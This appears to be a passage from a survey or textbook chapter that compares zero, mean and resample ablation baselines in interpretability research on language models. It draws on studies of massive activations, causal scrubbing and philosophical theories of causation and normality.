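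The problem is more serious for whole attention heads, whose outputs can include a large constant part. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda: suppose a head adds 100 to the residual stream on every input. The head carries no information about the input, but later layers were trained with the 100 in place, so removing it could ruin the model's predictions. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave this as a reason to avoid zero ablation in their study of GPT-2 small. They called zero "an arbitrary value", noted that later parts of the model might rely on the average activation, and found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

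Experiments by García-Carrasco and colleagues on the same model suggest that these constants matter. They removed parts of GPT-2 small that it did not need for predicting the third letter of an acronym. When they deleted parts, they could shrink the model by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed. When they instead replaced parts with their average outputs, they could replace 142 of the 144 attention heads and the model still got every test example right. So on this task a constant could replace nearly all the heads, but many of them could not be removed without a replacement. This result concerns many heads at once, and zeroing any one of them could have little effect.

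Learned features can also be constant within a narrow set of inputs. In a LessWrong discussion, Caples describes a set of programming prompts on which a feature for "this is Python" is always active. The feature is important under zero ablation, since the model's predictions depend on which language the text is in, but not under mean ablation, because its average over these prompts is close to its value on each. Zero is an off state for this feature, so the choice of value isn't arbitrary. Zeroing the feature is a reasonable way to test whether the model uses the information that the text is Python, but this information doesn't explain why the model treats one Python prompt differently from another.

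*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) defends zero ablation on similar grounds. It measures how much a model's benchmark performance falls when a set of heads contributes nothing, so the constant part of a head's output counts as a contribution just as the rest does. This defense supports the conclusion that the model needs the head's output, but not the stronger claim that it needs what the head computes about the input.

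The same problem arises with images. One can test whether a classifier relies on part of a photograph by painting that part black, which sets its pixels to zero, but black is itself a color. Painting over a black cat hardly changes the pixels, so the cat could seem irrelevant even if the classifier relies on it. A black square painted on snow adds a conspicuous new object. Many image models also subtract an average color from the picture before processing it, so an input of zero represents a dull gray and black is a negative number.

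### Massive activations

Zero and the mean differ most for a few unusually large activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations in the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the rest. They counted an activation as massive if its size was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in only two residual stream dimensions, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. A short sentence has about 40,000 activations at a given layer, and at most four are massive.

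These activations are also nearly constant, whereas an ordinary activation has a standard deviation larger than its average. Over 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83.

Sun and colleagues set the massive activations either to zero or to their means over 100 texts at the layer where they first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), then let the model compute the rest as usual. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

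Setting the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity, while setting them to their means left it at 5.47. Average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75% with zeros, but was 68.94% with means. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm, so the damage was specific to the massive ones.

The model seems to use massive activations as a constant. After they appear, most attention goes to the tokens that carry them, and the vectors that attention heads collect from those tokens are nearly identical at every position. When Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with extra parameters that could supply such a constant directly, massive activations did not develop. Mao and colleagues have since found that in LLaMA-3.2-1B, they appear at the first token even when the input is random tokens, and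 that they depend on a single large value in the input to an early MLP block.

Normalization probably explains part of the damage. Before each component reads a token's vector, the model divides the vector by its root mean square. Two of the vector's 4,096 numbers are 2,557 and −1,507, which make the divisor about 46. Most of the others are smaller than 1, so setting the two large numbers to zero reduces the divisor to a small fraction of 46 and proportionally enlarges every other number the next component receives.

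In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the intervention on 18 models, 17 of which had massive activations. This table gives perplexity on the Wikipedia text. The first two rows are from Sun and colleagues, and the others are from Owen and colleagues, who began each text with the special start-of-text token.

| Model | Unmodified | Set to zero | Set to mean |
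|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B (2024) | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-13B (2024) | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-7B (2025) | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26.2 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The reanalysis confirmed that replacing massive activations with their means does almost no harm. The clearest exceptions came when Owen and colleagues left out the start token. The perplexity of Gemma-3-4B then rose from 8.47 to 9.00, a small but noticeable increase. They also confirmed that setting massive activations to zero makes LLaMA2-7B useless, although they measured a perplexity of 8,977 rather than infinity.

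The claim that models in general depend on massive activations did not hold up. GPT-2, OPT and Phi-4 barely changed when Owen and colleagues zeroed these activations, and they found no clear way to predict which models would fail. The extra parameters that prevented massive activations in GPT-2 also did not prevent them in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model. An activation can therefore be very large and constant without being necessary, and zeroing it is the only way to find out whether the model needs it.

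The LLaMA result shows why the baseline matters for explaining a single output. Suppose LLaMA2-7B completes a sentence about France with "Paris". Setting the massive activation at the first token to zero would almost certainly have changed that output, since the model can hardly predict anything without it, whereas setting it to its mean would have made almost no difference. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's rule, the activation would not count as a cause, like the oxygen in their match example, because a LLaMA2-7B whose massive activations are zero is much less normal than the actual one.

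### When zero and the mean agree

If a part's average activation is close to zero, the choice between zero and mean ablation should hardly matter. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the two baselines across seven models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, they used 500 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, to find the 1% of residual stream units that responded most differently to the two sentences. They then ablated these units and tested on another 500 pairs how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

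The drops in accuracy under zero ablation correlated closely with those under mean ablation in five models (Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral), with coefficients between 0.988 and 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2. The five models with high correlations had mean activations of around 0.0001 or less, while GPT-2's were often significantly different from zero.

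The high correlations don't show that zero ablation would agree with setting each unit to its own mean. As Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their method, they set every ablated unit to the same value, the average over all units in all layers. In five models that average was almost zero, so close agreement with zero ablation was nearly guaranteed. An average over all units can also be near zero when individual units have large positive and negative averages that cancel out, as LLaMA2-7B's two massive dimensions partly do.

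The disagreement in the other two models is more informative. Averaged over all seven models, zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61%, and zeroing randomly chosen units lowered it by 1.68%. Setting units to their mean instead lowered accuracy by 7.88% for the selected units and 5.82% for the random ones. The selected units looked almost equally important under both methods, but the gap between them and random units was about two thirds smaller with the mean. That gap is the evidence that the selected units have something to do with grammar.

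*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which zero and mean ablation of attention heads had similar effects. Zeroing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for math word problems lowered the score by 40.6 points, and mean ablation of the same heads lowered it by 36.3, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the test. Apparently, most of what zeroing removed from these heads was specific to the input.

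A component can thus be active without contributing to a difference in behavior, or contribute while inactive. A head that adds the same large vector on every input is always active, but it can't explain why the model answered one prompt differently from another. Zero ablation can still give it a large effect. A feature that would have triggered a refusal may be at zero on a harmless request, and the model answers because the feature is inactive. Zero ablation replaces zero with zero in this case, so it measures no effect.

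## Mean ablation: absence as the average state

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of inputs, so a feature counts as absent when it is at its average level rather than at zero. If a head adds the same vector on every input, mean ablation leaves that vector in place.

### Computing the average

The researcher chooses a reference distribution, runs the model on a sample of inputs from it, and averages the activation across them. The researcher then runs the model on the input of interest, replaces the actual activation with that average, and recomputes everything that depends on it.

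A language model computes each activation once for every token, so the researcher also has to choose between one average over all tokens and a separate average for each position in the text. For example, the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B is about 2,557 at the first token, while the same dimension has ordinary values at almost every other token. Over texts of 1,000 tokens, the average over all tokens would be in the single digits. Setting the first token's activation to that value would be much like zeroing it, whereas using the first token's own average does almost no harm.

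A separate average for each position makes sense only if the position plays the same role in every text. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates to generate unfinished sentences about two people, such as Mary and John, in which John gives something to someone. They tested whether GPT-2 small would name Mary as the recipient. The same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so they averaged each head's output separately for each template.

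Averaging over a narrower set of prompts leaves fewer examples for each average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) report in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that Wang and colleagues had about seven examples per template. If an activation has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of seven independent examples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{7}$, or about $0.38\sigma$, so the baseline still depends considerably on which examples were sampled. Miller and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. This share rose steadily as they averaged over more examples, although the model, heads and task stayed the same.

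### The constant part and the varying part

*Thinking Sparks!* gives a formula that makes the comparison with zero ablation clear. Let $a_{h,t}(x)$ be the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream at position $t$ on input $x$, and let $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference distribution. The head's average at that position is

$$\mu_{h,t} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}}\left[a_{h,t}(x')\right].$$

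Any activation is then its average plus a deviation that depends on the input. If we write $m$ for the average, $d(x)$ for the deviation, and drop the subscripts, we get

$$a(x) = m + d(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only $d(x)$.

In the made-up refusal example, the model's score was $10 + 2a$, the feature's average was 2 and its activation on the request was 3. So $m = 2$ and $d(x) = 1$. Zero ablation lowered the score by 6, of which 4 came from the average and 2 from the deviation. Mean ablation lowered it by 2. More generally, if the score is $c + wa$ for some constants $c$ and $w$, the two effects are

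$$E_0(x) = wm + wd(x), \qquad E_m(x) = wd(x).$$

The deviations average to zero over the reference distribution because $m$ is the average. The score here is linear, so the effects of mean ablation also average to zero, however large they are on particular inputs.

For some heads, what mean ablation removes and what it keeps have a natural interpretation. Wang and colleagues found heads that copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the end, where the model has to predict it. Mean ablation removes the information about which name the head is copying but keeps the information that it is copying a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the right baseline depends on the question. We should use zero ablation to study what makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if we take for granted that it will produce a name and want to study what determines which one.

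They also describe a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because a program generated its weights. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection gives an attention head information about positions, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, while replacing its value with its value on another input preserves it. A separate average for each position would also preserve it, but a single average over all positions would not, because the head would then receive the same signal at every position.

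*Thinking Sparks!* uses this formula but adopts zero ablation for its experiments. It studies mathematical reasoning, where prompts differ in length and content and the same position can fall at different stages of a solution. The researchers found it hard to construct a reference distribution that matched their prompts. In a pilot experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, they mean-ablated two groups of five heads, one they had linked to reasoning and one they had linked to the base model. Ablating either group lowered the score on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions from about 60 to about 50, so the method did not distinguish the groups.

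This is an understandable practical reason, but it doesn't show that mean ablation gave the wrong answer, since the two groups may have been about equally important. In the main experiments on the same model and competition, zeroing reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, and zeroing base-model heads lowered it to 53.0. Zero ablation distinguished the groups, but it made the base-model heads look more important. Zeroing a third group, which the researchers had linked to trivia questions, reduced the model's scores to zero on all four tests. Mathematical reasoning presumably doesn't depend on trivia to that extent, so zeroing these heads may simply have broken the model.

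### A rock in a sealed room

The difference between zero and the mean resembles a puzzle in Hall's *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007). A sealed room contains a rock and an alarm that goes off if any part of the room is a vacuum. The alarm is silent, and the puzzle is whether the rock is keeping it silent.

Whether the rock is keeping the alarm silent depends on what would be in its place if it were not there. If nothing replaced it, the vacuum would set off the alarm, so the rock is keeping it silent. If air replaced it, the alarm would be silent anyway, so the rock has nothing to do with it. The rock is absent in both cases, but air seems the more natural choice because it fills the parts of the room where there is no rock.

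Zero ablation is like replacing the rock with a vacuum, and mean ablation is like replacing it with air. Later layers can react to zero ablation as the alarm reacts to the vacuum. In Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100, removing the 100 may disrupt those layers for reasons unrelated to the input. A researcher who sees the disruption could conclude that the head was responsible for the output, just as someone who imagines a vacuum could conclude that the rock was responsible for the silence.

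But air is the natural replacement for the rock only because air fills the room. If the room held a vacuum and the alarm went off when it detected air, we would imagine a vacuum in place of the rock. What usually fills the space depends on the surroundings, and for an activation, the researcher chooses the surroundings by choosing the reference distribution.

### How the reference distribution sets the default

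Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on French text and 0 on everything else. If 1% of a sample of general web text is French, the feature's average over the sample is 0.08. On a French prompt, mean ablation lowers the activation from 8 to 0.08, which is almost the same as zeroing it. If the researcher instead takes the average over a French test set, the average is 8, so mean ablation leaves the activation unchanged.

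Mixed samples give results in between. If a share $p$ of the sample is French, the average is $8p$. If the model's score for some French word is again linear in the activation, with weight $w$, the effect of mean ablation on a French prompt is

$$E_m = w(8 - 8p) = 8w(1 - p).$$

The effect is $7.92w$ when 1% of the sample is French, $4w$ when half of it is, and zero when all of it is, even though the network, the prompt and the feature are the same in each case. So the feature causes the model to favor the French word when we compare the prompt with ordinary web text, but not when we compare it with other French text.

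Defaults in everyday reasoning also change with what we take as given. *Graded Causation and Defaults* defines a default as what we assume to be the case when we have no additional information. If we hear only that Tweety is a bird, we assume that Tweety flies, but we withdraw the assumption if we then hear that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, we should expect the French feature to be off if we know only that a text comes from the web, but on once we know that the text is French. A narrow reference distribution builds this knowledge into the default.

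Researchers often design the distribution so that the average lacks the information they want to study. In Wang and colleagues' original task, every sentence repeats one of the names. The model has to detect this repetition to choose the other name, but an average over these sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the repetition. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* similarly tests mean ablation with averages over altered versions of each task's inputs.

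*How to think step-by-step* (2024), a study of multi-step reasoning in a language model, reports that zeroing parts of the model disrupted its computation. The researchers switched to averages over reasoning problems built from "false ontologies", sets of untrue statements about categories. Such an average presumably preserves what these problems have in common, so a part that only detects that the text is a reasoning problem would seem unimportant.

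A distribution is harder to design for ordinary text, which has no template to alter. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, when they looked for the attention heads that Llama models use to classify the sentiment of Indonesian texts. They treated a head's average as background and its deviation from that average as signal, so the choice of average determined what counted as signal. They averaged over equal numbers of texts with each label to approximate what they call "a neutral operating point".

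Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on positive reviews and −4 on negative ones. If three quarters of the sample are positive, the average is 2, so mean ablation would set the activation to 2 on every review. That would lower it by 2 on positive reviews and raise it by 6 on negative ones. The feature would seem three times as important for negative reviews, only because the sample contained fewer of them. With a balanced sample, the average is 0 and the activation changes by 4 on both kinds of review.

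Mean ablation with balanced averages did distinguish between groups of heads. In Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the selected heads, about 63 of the model's 512, reduced accuracy on Indonesian by 52.8% of its original value. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads reduced it by 14.1%. Nur'aini and colleagues selected heads by estimating how much their deviations from these same averages supported the correct label. This favors a large effect, because mean ablation removes those deviations. However, zeroing the selected heads also did the most damage on average, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the baseline. The result suggests that the difficulty in *Thinking Sparks!* comes from long and varied solutions to math problems rather than from natural text as such.

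### Averages that no input produces

A common argument for mean ablation, made in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, is that averages reduce the risk of giving the model activations that never occur in ordinary use. This is true for an activation that stays close to its average, such as a massive activation, but not for many others, because an average can be a value that the activation never takes.

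Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean activation is 0.1, a value it may never take. When the feature is active, mean ablation lowers it from 10 to 0.1, which is close to zero ablation. When it is inactive, mean ablation raises it from 0 to 0.1. This may be harmless for one feature, but a researcher who ablates a thousand such features at once adds a thousand small vectors to the residual stream, a combination that no text would produce.

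A feature's average activation also may not produce its average effect. Suppose a later neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 5)$, where $a$ is the feature's activation. It outputs 5 on the 1% of inputs where the feature is active and zero on the rest, so its average output is 0.05. At the feature's average activation of 0.1, its output is zero. The difference is small here, but it would grow with the weight the network gives this neuron.

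When a feature has two typical values, mean ablation can set it to a value it never takes. If an activation $a$ is −2 on half of inputs and 2 on the other half, its mean is 0, so mean and zero ablation are the same operation. Suppose that two later ReLU neurons together compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$, which is the absolute value of $a$. This sum is 2 on every input, but mean ablation reduces it to 0.

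Wang and colleagues claim, and Miller and colleagues repeat, that mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the reference distribution. This example shows that the claim is only partly true. Mean ablation preserves the average and anything that later layers compute linearly from it. It can destroy other things that are equally constant, such as the size of this activation, and the network may depend on them.

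Whole components have the same problem in many dimensions. Suppose a head writes one of 100 equally likely vectors, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Their average points equally toward all 100 and has length 0.1, much shorter than anything the head writes. If the head copies names, the average is a faint mixture of every name rather than a typical name. Adding the same large vector to all 100 would make the average more representative, because averaging preserves what the vectors share.

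So we shouldn't expect mean ablation always to be gentler. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares the two baselines for neurons in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to help train it to give better ones. Mean ablation consistently gave more variable results across models than zero ablation, so the researchers used zero. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that zero ablation was noisy, because they ablated attention heads, which can have large constant outputs, whereas a neuron that is usually near zero has little constant output to preserve.

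### Mean, median and mode

For mean ablation, Kryvosheieva and colleagues averaged each unit's activation over the last tokens of grammatical sentences and described the result as the value that a unit "typically takes" for such sentences. This fits the idea that a default is what is statistically normal. But Halpern and Hitchcock's statistical sense of "normal" covers both the mean and the mode (the most common value), and these can be far apart. The median is another candidate.

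| Feature | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 on every input (French feature, French texts) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 on 1% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 or 2, equally often | 0 | Any value from −2 to 2 | −2 and 2 |

Under Halpern and Hitchcock's rule, an alternative must be at least as normal as what actually happened. Whether the average passes depends on how we measure normality. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) points out that Halpern and Hitchcock rank worlds without using probabilities, even for statistical normality. With a network, a researcher can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each value occurs. When the rarely active feature is at 10, that value has a probability of 1%, compared with 99% for zero and 0% for the average, 0.1. So by frequency, zero is an acceptable alternative and the average isn't.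 If we instead count a value as normal when it is close to a common one, the average passes too.

The choice between defining normality by frequency and by the average matters more when a feature has two typical values, such as 2 and −2. If the feature is at 2 and we go by frequency, we can't compare it with the average of 0, but we can compare it with −2, which is just as common. We are then comparing two ordinary states, as with the two positions of Gallow's switch, and neither is the feature's absence. If we go by the average, the most normal value is 0, even though it never occurs. That seems a poor interpretation of "normal".

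For a single feature, the median or mode usually represents the statistically normal state better than the mean does. A rarely active feature has a median and mode of zero, so setting it to either is the same as zero ablation, which fits the idea that such a feature is normally off. Pochinkov and colleagues similarly set neurons in attention heads to their most common activations.

Replacing the mean with the mode or median is harder for a whole component. A head may never output exactly the same vector twice, so finding the mode requires deciding which vectors are similar enough to count together. A researcher can take the median of each coordinate separately, but the result depends on the axes used to describe the vector. The mean avoids both difficulties. It is also the constant with the smallest average squared distance from the actual activations, so in that sense it changes them the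 least. But when a component has several typical outputs, no single constant can represent them all.

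## Resample ablation: absence as a value from another input

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different input. The replacement is therefore always a value that the component produces, which is not true of some averages.

### The procedure

As with mean ablation, the researcher starts by choosing a reference distribution. The steps for an input $x$ are then:

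1. Draw another input $x'$ from the reference distribution.
2. Run the model on $x'$ and record the activation $A(x')$.
3. Run the model on $x$, insert $A(x')$ in place of $A(x)$, and recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Subtract the new output from the original output.
5. Repeat with new draws, and report the average effect or the whole distribution of effects.

With $n$ draws, the average effect is

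$$\bar{E}(x) = \mathcal{M}(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{M}_A\big(x, A(x'_i)\big).$$

Studies often use few draws. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 16 for each feature, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses 12. In text, the researcher also has to decide which positions can supply a value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws from every position in 96 prompts, so a head at the end of a sentence may receive a value from the start of another.

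In the made-up refusal example, the model's score was $10 + 2a$, the model refused when the score was above 13, and the feature's activation was 3. Suppose that on other requests the activation is 0, 1, 2 or 5, equally often. Its average is then 2, as before, and the possible draws give these results:

| Value drawn | Score | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Complies |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | Complies |
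| 2 | 14 | 2 | Refuses |
| 5 | 20 | −4 | Refuses |

The average effect on the score is 2, the same as the effect of mean ablation. These two effects are always equal when the score is linear in the activation. But mean ablation left the refusal in place, while half of the draws remove it, and the average alone doesn't show this difference.

The averages can also differ when later layers are nonlinear. For the activation that is always −2 or 2, mean ablation changed the absolute value that later neurons compute, but resample ablation leaves it at 2, whichever value the researcher draws. More generally, resampling preserves any result that later layers compute from this activation alone, if that result is the same on every input in the reference distribution.

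### Independent draws and paired inputs

Researchers use "resample ablation" for two procedures. Li and Janson reserve it for the one above, in which $x'$ is independent of $x$. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it to mean replacing an activation with its value on a counterfactual version of the same input, written to pair with the original. Miller and colleagues use the term interchangeably with "activation patching", the usual name for copying activations from one run to another. According to their survey of earlier work, studies from 2020 and 2022 used this method to investigate gender bias and where a model stores facts.

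In one of Wang and colleagues' unfinished sentences, John and Mary go to a store and John buys flowers for someone. Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". If inserting a head's activation from the altered sentence makes the model predict "John", the head carries information about which name is repeated. The altered sentence provides a specific alternative, like the contrast value in Schaffer's account of causal claims. If the other sentence were drawn independently, it might be about the weather, and its activation could differ from the original in many ways.

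Li and Janson raise several objections to paired inputs. The two texts usually have to match at all but a few positions, someone has to design the pairs for each task, and suitable pairs may not exist for general behaviors. The replacement also depends on $x$, so it may still contain information that helps the model. In the example above, the activation from the altered sentence still reflects the store, the flowers and the fact that the answer is a name.

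This last objection is serious if we want to know how much a component contributes in total. It matters less if we want to know why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John". Both answers are names, so the information that the answer is a name can't explain the difference between them.

### The case for resampling in causal scrubbing

Much of the current use of independent draws goes back to *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research published in 2022. Li and Janson list four later studies that use the same kind of resampling.

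When researchers say that a component doesn't matter for some behavior, Redwood Research proposes that they mean the model may rely on the component's output having its usual range of values, but not on which value goes with which input. They can't mean the stronger claim that later layers never use the output, because then they could test it by replacing the output with an enormous number, which would wreck almost any model. Resample ablation tests the weaker claim by replacing the output with its value on a random other input, which keeps the usual range but breaks the connection with the current input.

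Redwood Research criticizes zero and mean ablation because they can put the model in states it doesn't normally reach, can change its measured performance unpredictably, and remove variation. To illustrate the second problem, suppose a model estimates house prices, and ablating a component gives it an unfamiliar value that happens to raise the estimates. The ablation will seem to hurt accuracy on houses the model already overprices and improve it on houses it underprices, but neither result is good evidence of what the component does.

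The argument is convincing for the claim that a component doesn't matter. If that claim is true, no draw should change the output much, so every draw is a fair test and none needs to represent the component's absence. If the output does change, we know that it depends on the activation, but not what to compare the activation with when we say that it caused the output.

Causal scrubbing is more elaborate than resample ablation. It tests an explanation of a whole network by making all the replacements that the explanation implies are harmless. For example, if the explanation says that a component only checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3, its activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4). Redwood Research tested explanations of a small model that checks whether parentheses balance. The model kept 88% of its performance under one explanation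 and 72% under a more detailed one. One of the authors later wrote that it was unclear what such percentages meant, and that few people had built on the method.

### A world with no inert state

Zero ablation and mean ablation each use one value to represent a feature's absence. Resample ablation uses many values, each taken from another input, and none is a better default than the others.

Hall describes a case in which no state could count as the default. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state step by step, according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. In Hall's version, the cells have four colors, and none is inert the way a dormant neuron is. "Had this cell not been red" therefore can't mean "had this cell been off", so we have to try every other color.

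Different replacement values may give conflicting results. Suppose a cell's neighbor turns blue if the cell is red or green, and yellow otherwise. The cell is red, so the neighbor turns blue. Its being red made a difference compared with blue or yellow, but not compared with green, which would also have turned the neighbor blue. Gallow's light switch also had no default, but it had only two positions, so "not left" could only mean "right".

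Resample ablation resembles Hall's procedure, except that it samples alternatives in proportion to how often they occur and sometimes draws the actual value again. Suppose the actual color is red, and 70% of cells are red, 20% are green, 5% are blue and 5% are yellow. A random draw gives blue or yellow, and so changes the neighbor's color, 10% of the time. If we exclude red, the neighbor changes a third of the time, and if we also weight the other three colors equally, it changes two thirds of the time. These results differ only because we chose the alternatives differently, since the automaton's rule and the actual events are the same in each case.

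### How people sample alternatives

One reason to weight alternatives by how common they are is that people may do the same when they judge causes. Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, proposed that people imagine alternatives at random but imagine normal ones more often. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turned this into a formula. Their measure of how strongly $C$ caused $E$, when both occurred, is

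$$\kappa(C, E) = P(C=0)\,N + P(C=1)\,S.$$

Here $P(C=1)$ is the chance of imagining that the cause occurs. It is higher when the cause is common and when it conforms to a rule. $N$ is the cause's necessity, the chance that the effect disappears if we remove the cause and keep the other relevant facts as they were. $S$ is its sufficiency, the chance that the effect occurs if we keep the cause and let the background vary. So people check whether the cause was necessary when they imagine it absent, and whether it was sufficient when they imagine it present.

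Suppose Billy and Suzy enter a room with a motion detector, and the detector goes off. Let $C$ be Billy's presence, and let $A$ be Suzy's. If the detector needs two people, Billy was necessary, so $N = 1$. He is sufficient only when Suzy is there too, so $S = P(A)$. Writing $P(C)$ for $P(C=1)$, we get

$$\kappa = 1 - P(C) + P(C)\,P(A).$$

If one person is enough to set off the detector, Billy was sufficient, but he was not necessary because Suzy was there too. Then $N = 0$, $S = 1$ and $\kappa = P(C)$.

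Suppose $P(A) = 0.5$ and Billy's presence becomes abnormal, with $P(C)$ falling from 0.9 to 0.1. His causal strength rises from 0.55 to 0.95 if the detector needs two people, but falls from 0.9 to 0.1 if it needs only one. Earlier studies had often found that people see abnormal events as stronger causes, but Icard and colleagues knew of no previous work that considered the opposite effect.

They tested it in two experiments, each with four stories. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy, or some other candidate, had caused the outcome. In the first experiment, which had 426 participants after exclusions, the candidate either broke a rule or followed it. In the second, which had 370, the candidate was either unusual or usual.

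| Experiment | Both needed: abnormal | Both needed: normal | Either enough: abnormal | Either enough: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 5.61 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequency | 5.58 | 4.58 | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The reversal appeared in both experiments but was smaller than the familiar effect in each. It is hard to explain as a simple tendency to blame rule-breakers, because participants considered a rule-breaker less of a cause when either person was enough. But the experiments tested only the pattern of ratings, and Icard and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people reach them by sampling.

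Resample ablation matches the first part of this account well. A common activation is more likely to be drawn than a rare one. When the drawn value differs from the actual one, the researcher keeps the rest of the input fixed and checks whether the output changes, which tests necessity.

Resample ablation differs from the theory when the draw is the same as the actual value. In the theory, a person then tests sufficiency instead, while in ablation nothing changes and the researcher records an effect of zero. Resample ablation therefore measures only the first term, $P(C=0)\,N$. If we treat the detector as a small network and ablate Billy's presence, the chance that a draw silences it is $1 - P(C)$ when both people are needed. This chance is higher when his presence is unusual, as in people's judgments. When either person is enough, the chance is zero however normal his presence is, but participants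 gave such causes middling ratings that depended on normality.

A researcher could measure the missing term by reversing the procedure, running the model on an altered input and inserting activations from the original one, as Miller and colleagues describe. If a feature's activation produces the original output in many different contexts, it is sufficient in roughly the sense Icard and colleagues intend.

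Two other differences would remain. The chance of drawing an activation depends only on its frequency in the reference distribution, while people also take rules into account. The formula also covers only causes that are either present or absent. Extending it to causes with more than two values is left for later research, so it does not yet apply to most activations.

### Noisy draws and repeated draws

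Resample ablation usually changes an activation more than mean ablation does. Mean ablation changes it by $d(x)$, its deviation from the average, while resample ablation changes it by $d(x) - d(x')$, where $x'$ is the other input. If the deviations have variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change is $\sigma^2$ for mean ablation and $2\sigma^2$ for resample ablation with independent draws, so the typical change is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large with resampling.

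*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* uses this fact to explain a result from an image classifier. Across 50,000 images, resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation for seven of the model's 12 blocks, and did not do significantly less for any block. A larger disturbance would be expected to do more harm, so the extra damage doesn't show that these blocks carry more information than mean ablation revealed.

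The spread is especially wide when an activation has two typical values. Ahmad and colleagues consider pairs of inputs on which a unit has the values $a_T$ and $a_F$. With $m$ as the midpoint of the two, they place any replacement value $v$ on a common scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a_F - a_T}.$$

When the model processes the input that gives $a_T$, the actual value is at $\lambda = 1$, the other input's value is at −1, and the midpoint is at 0. On the earlier direction, true statements give 4 and false ones give −4. If the pool of other inputs contains equal numbers of each, half of the draws for a true statement leave the value at 4 and half reverse it to −4.

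A fair coin flip between 1 and −1 has a variance of 1. Ahmad and colleagues measured variances from 1.35 to 2.48, presumably because the two values also differ from pair to pair. At a variance of 2.48, the average position over 16 draws has a standard error of about 0.39, on a scale where the two typical values are only 2 apart.

Resample ablation can miss the effect of a feature that is usually off, because most draws repeat the value it already has. Take again the feature that is at 10 on 1% of inputs and at 0 on the rest. On an input where it is off, 99% of draws also give 0. The chance that 16 draws are all 0 is $0.99^{16}$, about 85%. In that case the researcher would record no effect, even if turning the feature on would completely change the output.

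Excluding the actual value would solve this. Icard and colleagues define an intervention that does so by giving the actual value a probability of zero and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1. For the feature above, every draw would then be 10. But most activations are continuous and almost never repeat exactly, so the researcher would have to decide how different a value must be to count as an alternative.

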